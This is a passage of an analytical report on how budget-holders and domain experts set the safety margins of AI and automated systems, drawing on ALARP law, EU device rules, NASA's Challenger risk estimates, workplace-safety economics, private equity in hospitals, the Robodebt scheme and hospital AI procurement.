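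Whose losses count is often settled early and with little discussion. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get emphasis and which stakeholders have a say. A finance director who leaves out the patient's loss may be doing the job, since the hospital's accounts record what the hospital spends. But the clinician's figures are also lopsided, because they include the patient's loss from a miss but not from a false alarm, such as a lost morning and some worry. If adding these losses brings the cost of a false alarm to $200, checking everybody costs $1.96 million and using the low threshold costs about $1.8 million, so the model is worth using after all.

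Even the hospital's own costs are easy to undercount. On the finance director's figures, the high threshold saves $99,000 compared with having no model, but this excludes the cost of the model itself. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians an AI scribe at no apparent extra cost per user, and had a ten-person team to install and support it. Support on anything like that scale would cancel the $99,000 saving. The paper advises hospitals to also count validation, monitoring, oversight and any rights to patient data that the vendor receives.

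### The British test: gross disproportion

The law sometimes decides whose losses count. British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", essentially the standard that the NHS trust in the last section applies to significant risks. Under a test from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, employers must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by the workplace safety regulator for its own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

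The British test can require a precaution even when it costs more than it is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. Suppose the hospital puts the cost of a miss at $10,000 and already uses the low threshold. Checking everybody would add 8,300 false alarms, at a cost of $415,000, and prevent 30 misses worth $300,000. This would fail an ordinary analysis, but the cost is only about 1.4 times the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion.

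HSE has no formula for the size of the multiple and judges case by case, though its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Even a factor of 2 would require the hospital to check everybody. In the threshold formula, that factor doubles the cost of a miss, which roughly halves the threshold, from 0.5% to 0.25%.

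The test also prevents a company from judging a precaution only by its effect on the company's own finances. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the benefits of a precaution include lives saved and lower costs for the emergency services, while any savings to the company are subtracted from the precaution's cost. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019) warns that HSE will not consider the size or financial position of whoever is responsible for the risk, so an organisation cannot justify omitting a precaution by saying it cannot afford it.

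Where an industry has recognised good practice, HSE expects companies to follow it, and they may not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from it or as their only argument. Many uses of AI are too new to have any such practice, so cost-benefit analysis will probably matter more there than in a factory. HSE also expects companies to check whether changing their assumptions changes the result, particularly when they want to show that they need to do nothing more.

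The legal basis is less solid than the regulator's confidence suggests. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a trade publication for safety professionals, points out that the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim and long predates the 1974 Act that HSE enforces. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. Still, the method is in regular use. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), for example, sets out how pipeline operators apply it when people living nearby face more than a broadly acceptable risk.

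### The EU rule for medical devices

European law on medical devices, which covers much diagnostic software, leaves less room for considering cost. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", meaning as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. For a diagnostic model, this suggests that the maker should keep lowering the threshold until the harm to patients from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of extra detections. The comparison would include any harm from a needless check but not the $50 for the nurse's time.

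Manufacturers disputed this wording for years. In 2012 the European edition of the international standard for device risks, ISO's *Medical devices* (2007), gained an annex on the directives then in force. The annex barred manufacturers from using the British-style test to bring in economic considerations. A group of certifiers and manufacturers objected in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that, on a strict reading, a company would never know when to stop reducing a risk, and some patients would lose access to affordable devices. They also pointed to a recital in one of the directives that mentioned economic considerations. The European Commission did not accept the paper. The group, which included employees of Philips and Siemens, still agreed that safety "must not be traded off against business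 perspectives".

The 2017 regulation made the balance of benefit and risk the stopping point, but its definition doesn't mention cost. The current standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), leaves manufacturers to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the European edition requires these to comply with the regulation. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group on the standard and was also a member of the 2014 group, writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that top management sets the policy behind these criteria. Companies can take the stopping point from published standards that describe the state of the art. Cost probably still influences the stopping point in that case, because an industry's normal precautions are ones its companies could afford.

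These duties fall on the manufacturer. A hospital that buys the device and can adjust its threshold makes its own decision, and its finance director can argue for the $950 there without breaking the device rules. Those rules may change, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) proposes amendments to simplify them.

### Should anyone do these sums at all?

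The main argument for pricing errors openly is that money spent on one precaution is not available for another. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of standard values for preventing a death or other harm, and predicts that this will increase protection in some areas and reduce it in others. In the hospital, moving from the low threshold to checking everybody costs about $13,800 for each miss prevented. If more nurses on the night shift could prevent equally serious harm for $5,000 a case, the same $415,000 would help 83 patients instead of 30. A hospital that refuses on principle to put a price on a miss has no way of noticing this difference.

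If the hospital currently checks nobody and sees 10,000 such patients a year, then each year it cautiously waits for a better model, it also misses 120 cases that the existing one would have caught, even at its high threshold. People at a launch meeting can easily overlook these patients, because no system made an error in their case.

The exact costs of errors are often unknown, but a rough estimate can be enough to make a choice. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, uses net benefit even though it concedes that the underlying gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The hospital needs to know only whether a miss costs more or less than $1,200, which most people could judge for a serious illness. Li and Hai suggest something similar for their committees of AI models: looking for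 a voting rule that remains best across the whole plausible range of costs. Not knowing the costs is a bigger problem when the plausible range extends to both sides of a break-even point, because the calculation can't settle the choice and somebody has to take responsibility for a judgement.

Cost estimates for errors are also easy to manipulate. Whoever prepares them can usually find a defensible cost that gives the answer they wanted, and a total in dollars looks more objective than an opinion. Publishing the break-even figure next to the estimate helps, since readers can see how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision.

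A third problem is that a total does not show which patients bear the losses. Under the high threshold, 50 more patients suffer a serious loss so that 1,200 others avoid a small one. It is not obvious that any number of small losses should outweigh a serious one. Measuring patients' losses partly by their earnings makes the problem worse, because a missed illness then counts for less in a poor district than in a rich one.

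The argument about scarce money depends on the savings going to another precaution. If the finance director gets the high threshold, the hospital itself saves $12,500. It doesn't have to spend that on night nurses, and may just use it to reduce the deficit. A clinician asked to accept 50 more missed cases so that the money can be put to better use can reasonably ask to see that use in the budget first.

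## What research shows about managers, specialists and financial pressure

The finance director and the clinician in the last section are invented, so their disagreement is not evidence about real budget-holders and domain experts. If the two groups do differ, the cause could be their training and temperament, their incentives, or the information they get. Putting a clinician in charge of a sepsis model would help if the cause is training and temperament. But if the cause is incentives, a clinician given the finance director's savings target may soon choose the same threshold the finance director would.

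The research comes from space flight, factories, mines, airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants, and none of it compares budget-holders with domain experts setting the safety margin of the same AI system. Most studies track injuries, infections or deaths when a company's finances or owners change, so researchers have to infer the decisions in between.

### Failure estimates at NASA

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

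The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the crew. The engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk implies one or two losses over that many flights. If management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, so the engineers were much closer. The two groups disagreed about probabilities but may not have disagreed about values, since a manager who sincerely believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 can care about astronauts as much as anyone.

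The two sides also reasoned differently. NASA's range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

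He offered two explanations for the gap but didn't choose between them. Management may have exaggerated to keep government money coming, which would be an incentive problem, or it may have believed its own figure because it barely communicated with its engineers, which would be an information problem. A much better estimate was available inside the agency. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the risk from the main engines at 1 in 300, while the management they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000.

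Feynman did not see standards slipping in the shuttle's onboard software, as he had in its boosters and engines. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as serious, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. NASA ran both the software and the hardware work, which is some evidence against blaming the character of its managers.

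All this evidence comes from one agency after a disaster, and partly from informal interviews. Commissions of inquiry rarely investigate agencies whose managers judged a risk correctly. Disagreements about an AI system's everyday errors should also be easier to settle than disagreements about shuttle losses, because people can check a sample of cases, as in the last section. Rare failures are more like shuttle losses. If an AI agent might one day delete a company's customer records, a year without an accident is consistent with almost any estimate of that risk.

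### Experts' own errors

Feynman collected four estimates of the risk of failure per mission for the main engines alone. The last column shows what each estimate would imply over all the shuttle's missions.

| Who | Estimated risk | Failures expected in 135 missions |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 0.45 |
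| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

The experts' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was proportionally closer to that of NASA's management than to that of the engineers at Marshall, perhaps partly because Rocketdyne sold the engines. A vendor's data scientists are in a similar position when a hospital asks them how often their model fails.

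The independent engineer may have been too pessimistic. No shuttle was lost to a main engine, and the chance of that would have been about 7% if the risk had stayed at 2 in 100. At 1 in 100 the chance would have been 26%, and NASA improved the engines over the years, so the estimate could still have been fair in 1986. The record also doesn't show whether Marshall or Rocketdyne was right, because a risk of 1 in 300 would give no failures 64% of the time.

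Experts can have reasons to be too cautious. A radiologist is likely to hear about a missed tumour when a colleague finds it a year later, but much less likely to hear about a healthy patient who slept badly for a week before a needless scan. Experts can also have a professional interest in the outcome. A medical board that judges a system for renewing prescriptions, as Utah's did, is judging a competitor to its own profession, so its expertise doesn't make it neutral, though its judgement may still be right.

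Technical knowledge also did not prevent the gradual loosening of the engines' certification rules, which Feynman traced. Originally, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the period NASA wanted to certify. NASA replaced parts so often that it began to apply the rule to parts instead of engines. Then cracks turned up in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made that the new limit, dropping the factor of two.

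Two turbines that ran for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Defenders of the 1,375-second limit pointed to a third that had run for 3,800 seconds, more than twice the limit, without cracking. They also argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that this last argument might be correct, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he complained that nobody knew whether they did.

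A team could do the same with a sepsis model that misses too many cases, by counting a miss only if the patient came to harm. Feynman thought the criteria changed, "often with apparently logical arguments", because engineers could not satisfy the original ones fast enough to keep to the launch schedule. People need some expertise to produce such arguments, and probably more to find the flaws in them.

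### When money is short

Workplace injuries are much more common than shuttle losses, and many American employers must record them, so researchers can compare thousands of workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the injury records of about 25,000 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year.

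That estimate compares each workplace with itself in other years, so it doesn't merely reflect heavy industries borrowing more and injuring more people. But worse management could still lead a company to borrow more and injure more people in the same year. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence of cause and effect. They looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three.

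- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies with such profits got a windfall and others did not.
- When credit markets seized up in 2007, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due had to find cash. They had presumably set those dates before anyone expected a crisis.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. Oil producers had more to spend on their other businesses, whose own markets the oil price might hardly affect.

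For each event, the researchers matched workplaces whose owners were affected with similar workplaces whose owners were not. If the injury rate fell from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100 workers in the first group and from 4.0 to 3.8 in the second, they would attribute 0.3 of the first group's 0.5 fall to the extra money, because the other 0.2 would probably have happened anyway.

Across the tests, injuries generally fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less, especially in companies with a lot of debt. An increase of one standard deviation in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test provides limited evidence because it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But any hidden cause would have to coincide with three unrelated events, so it is reasonable to conclude that cash flow affected injuries. Most of the managers were presumably the same before and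 after the tax change, so their training or temperament probably doesn't explain the change in injuries.

By contrast, Filer and Golbe had found in 2003 that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw answer that the sample was small and that a company can cut spending on safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

They also found that a company's market value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation of extra injuries. If injuries cause that loss, which the researchers can't prove, then companies short of cash are hurting their own shareholders by skimping on safety. A safety investment pays back slowly and its benefits are hard to quantify, so a company that needs cash this year may turn down even a profitable one. The same is probably true of human review of an AI system. A finance director who counted all the company's own losses,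 and nothing else, might want more review than the company feels able to buy.

Lenders are close to pure budget-holders. Loan contracts usually include conditions, and when a company breaks one, its lender gains a say in how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees. But companies that break loan conditions tend to be short of money already, so the effect of the lender's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the shortage.

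Strong demand can make a company less safe even as it brings in more cash. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. No single mine's accidents are likely to move the world price of a metal, so the study is good evidence that price changes caused the changes in safety. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. When the price is high, an hour spent on safety costs more in lost output. Shocks that gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable reduced injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw would predict. The effect of more valuable output generally outweighed the effect of extra cash. A company whose AI product is selling quickly is in a similar position to a mine in a boom, because it can easily pay for another month of testing but loses more revenue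 by delaying.

### When a target is close

Managers of listed companies also answer for quarterly profits, which analysts forecast, and missing a forecast even slightly can be expensive. eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), an article by two accounting professors about their own research.

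*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Just beating a forecast often means that managers strained to do it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the cut-off at two cents. In a sample of 868 companies, it reports median rates of 4.24 recorded injuries per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second. Caskey and Ozel's own summary puts the difference at roughly 12%.

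The comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts by a lot. Many of those must have been short of money, so financial hardship can't be the whole explanation. Among the companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries were higher where output per employee was higher and where discretionary spending had been cut more deeply. Caskey and Ozel had to use the broad category of discretionary spending because companies don't report safety spending separately.

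This is a correlation, and companies do not land just above a forecast at random. But the pattern was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and in companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all of these settings, an injury has consequences for the company that its managers are likely to notice. It is hard to see why higher insurance costs would weaken the pattern if the cause were simply that companies just above a forecast tend to have careless leaders. Caskey and Ozel suspect that managers under pressure overlook safety more than they knowingly trade it away.

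Airlines show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015). Accidents were most frequent when an airline was hitting its profit target, and less frequent when its profits were well above or below the target.

Falling well short of a target can even make managers more careful. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, examined whether airlines changed their fleets in response to safety problems. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their sales of aircraft by 55% after an accident that destroyed an aircraft, while the more profitable ones increased theirs by 29%. The less profitable airlines made the larger increase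 even though replacing aircraft is expensive, since an airline sells at a discount and buys at a premium. Gaba and Greve argue that a struggling airline might not survive another crash, so safety becomes the more urgent goal.

They measured aircraft sales, though, not later accidents, and they accept that safety records tend to decline when an airline's margins are low. Both findings can be true, because top managers choose the fleet with the last crash in mind, while a cut to maintenance or training may never come up as a safety question. A company in financial trouble might react similarly to an embarrassing AI failure, replacing the vendor while continuing to shrink its review team.

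### When the owners change

A private equity firm buys a company with its investors' money and a lot of debt, which the company must repay, and often sells it within three to seven years. When such a firm buys a hospital, the patients and their illnesses stay much the same, but the hospital's leaders answer more directly for financial returns.

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar ones, using Medicare records from up to three years before and after each purchase. Conditions that patients acquired in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25% relative to the other hospitals, an increase of 4.6 per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein, rose by 38% even though the hospitals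 inserted 16% fewer lines. Their patients were slightly younger and probably less ill, which should have lowered these rates. Death rates 30 days after discharge did not differ between the two groups.

A later study by the same group, Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, looked at emergency departments and did find more deaths, seven extra per 10,000 visits on a baseline of 52. The acquired hospitals had cut emergency department salaries by 18% relative to the others, and the researchers think staffing cuts are the likely explanation. The hospitals weren't mainly in financial trouble, since private equity firms tend to buy healthy ones that can carry more debt.

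Gao, Kim and Sevilir (2026), in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, reach a milder conclusion. They found that the number of core medical workers dropped after a purchase but later recovered, while cuts to administrative jobs lasted. Patients were less satisfied, but they found no evidence of more deaths or readmissions. Their data come from private insurance claims, so they may cover younger and healthier patients than the Medicare studies do. The result on deaths is also consistent with the finding on falls and infections, because most patients survive these. None of the studies assigned owners to hospitals at random, and buyers may pick hospitals that were about to change anyway. Even so, several years of data from before and after each purchase, with a comparison group, make a causal reading plausible.

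The results vary with the kind of care. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* compares homes owned by private equity with other for-profit homes. Emergency visits that good routine care can often prevent rose 13% more in the private equity homes, before adjustment for other differences. In primary care, Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and a modest fall in emergency visits (*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*).

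The result reverses in ordinary workplaces. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. The fall was 11% to 15%, according to UGA Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. Two of the researchers had earlier linked debt to injuries, and buyouts usually add debt, so they had some reason to expect injuries to rise.

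A 2018 draft by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw helps to explain the improvement. Injuries did not fall at companies that were already privately held, and the draft links the improvement to relief from stock market pressure for short-term results. This fits Caskey and Ozel's findings and evidence from coal mining. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry found that safety in American coal mines got much worse under publicly listed companies, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. They suggest that private owners' ties to the local community are part of the reason, which would mean that private and public owners differ in whose losses they consider.

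So whether financial owners are bad for safety seems to depend on how much harm costs them. A factory's injury record affects its insurance costs, and the next investor can check it before buying the company. Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger drops in injuries were more likely to be sold on the stock market. Patient falls also cost hospitals money, because Medicare pays less to hospitals that do badly on these conditions, but the penalty was apparently too small to protect staffing. Many AI errors cost the organisation that makes them even less.

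### When an accident stops the revenue

The nuclear industry is the best example of financial incentives favouring safety. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Regulators had previously set prices that covered a plant's costs, and critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety had improved at the sold reactors. The measures included fires, unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The sold reactors were also producing much more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more incidents.

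Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant costs very little to run once it is built, so a competitive owner loses a lot of profit each day it stands idle, and an unsafe event can close it for weeks. The old utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers, so they had less to lose.

Hausman cautions that the estimates are imprecise because serious events are rare, and that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly. The effect also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs. The comparison with reactors that kept their owners makes a causal effect plausible for routine safety, but not for catastrophic accidents.

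An AI system's budget-holder has a similar interest in safety only when errors interrupt income. If a payment system wrongly blocks every card on a Saturday, the finance director will want it fixed within the hour, but a hiring filter that quietly rejects good candidates can run for years without reducing anyone's bonus. Government can change this by giving a regulator the power to switch a system off, as Utah's AI office can with the Doctronic pilot.

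### Telling the causes apart

The NASA estimates are evidence about probabilities, while the studies of debt, targets and owners are mostly about incentives and whose losses count. This research contains almost nothing about how much weight managers and specialists give to each harm. The injury studies can't show it because they record how many people were hurt, not what anyone thought an injury was worth.

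If hospitals run by doctors have better results than hospitals run by professional managers, that doesn't prove the doctors caused the difference, because boards choose their chief executives. A famous hospital may find it easy to attract an eminent doctor, while a failing one may hire a manager known for turning hospitals around. A doctor who becomes chief executive also takes on the budget, and so faces much the same incentives as a manager.

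Researchers could learn more from an experiment. They could show several hundred finance directors and clinicians the model from the last section, with its high and low thresholds, and ask how many of the 1,250 patients flagged only at the low threshold are ill. The answers would show whether the groups differ about probabilities. Participants would then learn the true number, 50, and say how much the hospital should pay to prevent one miss, first counting only its own costs and then adding the patient's losses. If the groups agree on both amounts but choose different thresholds, they differ about whose losses count. If they disagree on the second amount, they differ at least partly in how much weight they give to the costs and losses of a miss.

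To test the causes, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that the nurses' pay comes out of their own budget. They would also pick half of each group at random to read a page on what happens to patients whose illness the hospital misses. If clinicians with the budget choose like finance directors, the incentive matters more than the training. If finance directors who have read the page choose like clinicians, the problem was a lack of information, which is easier to fix than incentives or training.

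People may choose differently in hypothetical scenarios than when a bonus is at stake. A hospital group could study more realistic decisions by moving the cost of checking alerts from the clinical budget to the finance department's in some randomly chosen hospitals, then recording each hospital's alert threshold a year later.

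## The business case and the purchase

An organisation can set much of a system's safety margin before any domain expert sees the system. It promises a saving in the business case, lists what suppliers must offer in the specification, and agrees what it will pay for in the contract. Each document can limit the threshold or the amount of human review.

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and pays radiologists $10 to read each one. The business case for an AI tool is that it will clear 60% of the scans as normal without a radiologist, saving $600,000 a year, and the finance director takes that sum out of next year's budget. Then the radiologists test the tool. If it clears only the 40,000 scans it scores as safest, it misses 4 cancers. If it clears 60,000, it misses 20. Clearing the last 20,000 scans therefore saves $200,000 and misses 16 more cancers, or $12,500 saved for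 each extra cancer missed. Whoever wrote the business case set the threshold at 60% without knowing how many cancers the tool would miss. The radiologists may well want to stop at 40,000 scans, but somebody would then have to find $200,000 that is no longer in the budget.

Vendors often promote AI as a way to save money. *2023 Industry Perceptions Survey on AI Adoption and Return on Investment* (Goldburgh, LaChance and colleagues, 2024) reports 36 interviews, mostly with companies that sell AI for medical imaging. When discussing how customers recoup their spending, interviewees mentioned efficiency 22 times, better care 10 times, needing fewer staff 6 times and more accurate detection 3 times. They also said radiologists were not the buyers in hospitals. The interviews are more than three years old, and the counts may understate the interest in accuracy, since an accurate tool also saves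 time.

Who starts the purchase also seems to matter. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people in and around hospitals in four European countries. When clinicians started the process, it tended to focus on medical quality, patient safety and workload. When managers led it, efficiency and cost became more prominent, although many interviewees saw these two sets of priorities as connected. Hospitals sometimes kept clinicians out of the early stages to protect their time, and then bought tools that did not suit the daily work. The formal analysis covers only the interviews from one German site, and the other sites checked its findings against their own interviews.

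### Robodebt

The Australian government budgeted for savings from its Robodebt scheme before anyone had established that the method worked. The scheme used automated data-matching, not machine learning. It compared two sets of government records and did simple arithmetic.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had earned more than they had reported. Its officials put the idea to two ministers in February 2015, and it went through Cabinet "with remarkable speed", according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw (2023). By May it was in the budget, in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching benefit records with tax records.

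The tax records showed what people had earned in a year, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The system therefore spread each person's annual earnings evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns. In January she finds a job, and by the end of June she has earned $26,000. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only $100 a fortnight while she was out of work. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $500 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes $6,500.

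Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the plan might not comply with the law. The February 2015 paper to the ministers said that legislation would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

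The scheme also removed most human review. Previously, when the two sets of records disagreed, an officer would usually look into the case and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, and if they did not, the system could use the average. A critic of the scheme writing in LSJ, a journal for lawyers, describes this as moving the burden of proof from the benefits agency to recipients. Averaging might have been a reasonable way to choose cases for an officer to review, but the scheme treated its results as debts.

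The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Holmes wrote in the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Albanese quoted.

The average sum wrongly recovered was about A$2,000 per person, enough to pay for many hours of an officer's time. Proper checks would have shown that many of the debts did not exist, which probably threatened the savings more than the cost of staff did.

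This may also help explain why the scheme lasted so long, since anyone who wanted to end it had to say how the government would replace the savings. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and the department hired the consultants PwC to help with its operational problems, according to the country's anti-corruption commission (NACC, 2026), but neither step stopped the scheme.

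### Specialists on the panel: chest imaging in the NHS

In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks, covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Domain experts helped choose the tools. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied 10 of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), using 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

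Each network set up a panel to write a specification and score the suppliers' tenders. The panels included radiologists, radiographers (who take the images), chest clinicians and IT specialists. Expertise in finance and procurement varied more. Each network received an average of 6.6 tenders, all from suppliers that had already passed national checks on safety and data protection. Panel members scored the tenders separately before agreeing on a winner, which helped when some trusts already knew a supplier and preferred to stay with it. Most of the chosen tools had scored highest on quality.

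That result suggests that the specialists had some influence, but several of them doubted that they could tell the tenders apart. Some said they lacked knowledge of AI. A radiologist can judge whether an AI tool has marked the right spot on a scan without knowing whether the supplier tested it on the right patients. Others had to read so much technical material that they could easily miss something important. Suppliers also rarely adapted their tenders to the local IT systems, even though the specifications described those systems. Some networks asked members to score only the criteria they knew about, which made the work manageable but left fewer people checking each score.

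The 10 networks chose only two of the 16 suppliers that tendered. The networks shared template specifications and sample questions, and their panels had to rely on what the suppliers submitted. Those two suppliers may have been the best, but the panels' separate choices are weaker evidence of that than ten independent tests would be.

The panels also did not control everything, because the national programme had already decided to spend the money on AI instead of more radiologists and had set the aims of faster diagnosis, smaller backlogs and less pressure on staff. It required staff to finish their own reading of a scan before they looked at the AI's. This protects patients from a radiologist who trusts the tool too much, but it limits the time saved, because the AI can't shorten a reading that is already finished. Most of the time savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as putting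 urgent scans at the top of the list.

The timetable was also too optimistic. NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and the first use in clinics a month later. In the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, the contracts came in March, May and September 2024. Governance rules differed from trust to trust, suppliers that lost bids complained or took legal action, and staff had little time in winter. By June 2025 the tools were in use at 43 of the 66 trusts. Some of this delay improved safety, because hospitals tested the tools on old scans and then ran them in "shadow mode", where the AI processes new scans without affecting care. A business case that counted savings from December 2023 would have put pressure on hospitals to cut back this testing.

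The delays prevented Ramsay and colleagues from studying errors, patient outcomes or costs. Their evaluation shows that specialists can take part in a large purchase and favour quality, but it does not show whether the panels chose a wider safety margin than finance directors would have.

### A staged selection: McLeod Health

McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, bought an AI scribe by making the vendors do the work in front of the people who would judge it, rather than by relying on written tenders. Frost, Collier and colleagues, who took part in the selection, describe it in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026).

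Three doctors saw 15 simulated patients. The staff who played them had strong accents, interrupted, or brought relatives who contradicted them. Each vendor's software recorded the visits and wrote the notes, which the vendors could not edit. A panel of 25 people from clinical care, operations, billing and patient satisfaction ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. McLeod dropped one of the four vendors over its price and contract terms.

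The vendor with the best notes scored 57 points for them, against 44 for the runner-up, but still lost. In the second stage, the two vendors demonstrated their products inside the hospital's record system. Of the nearly 20 doctors who watched both demonstrations, 90% preferred the runner-up, and so did the IT reviewers, mainly because it could do more, such as summarising charts and helping with billing codes. McLeod then cancelled a planned side-by-side trial.

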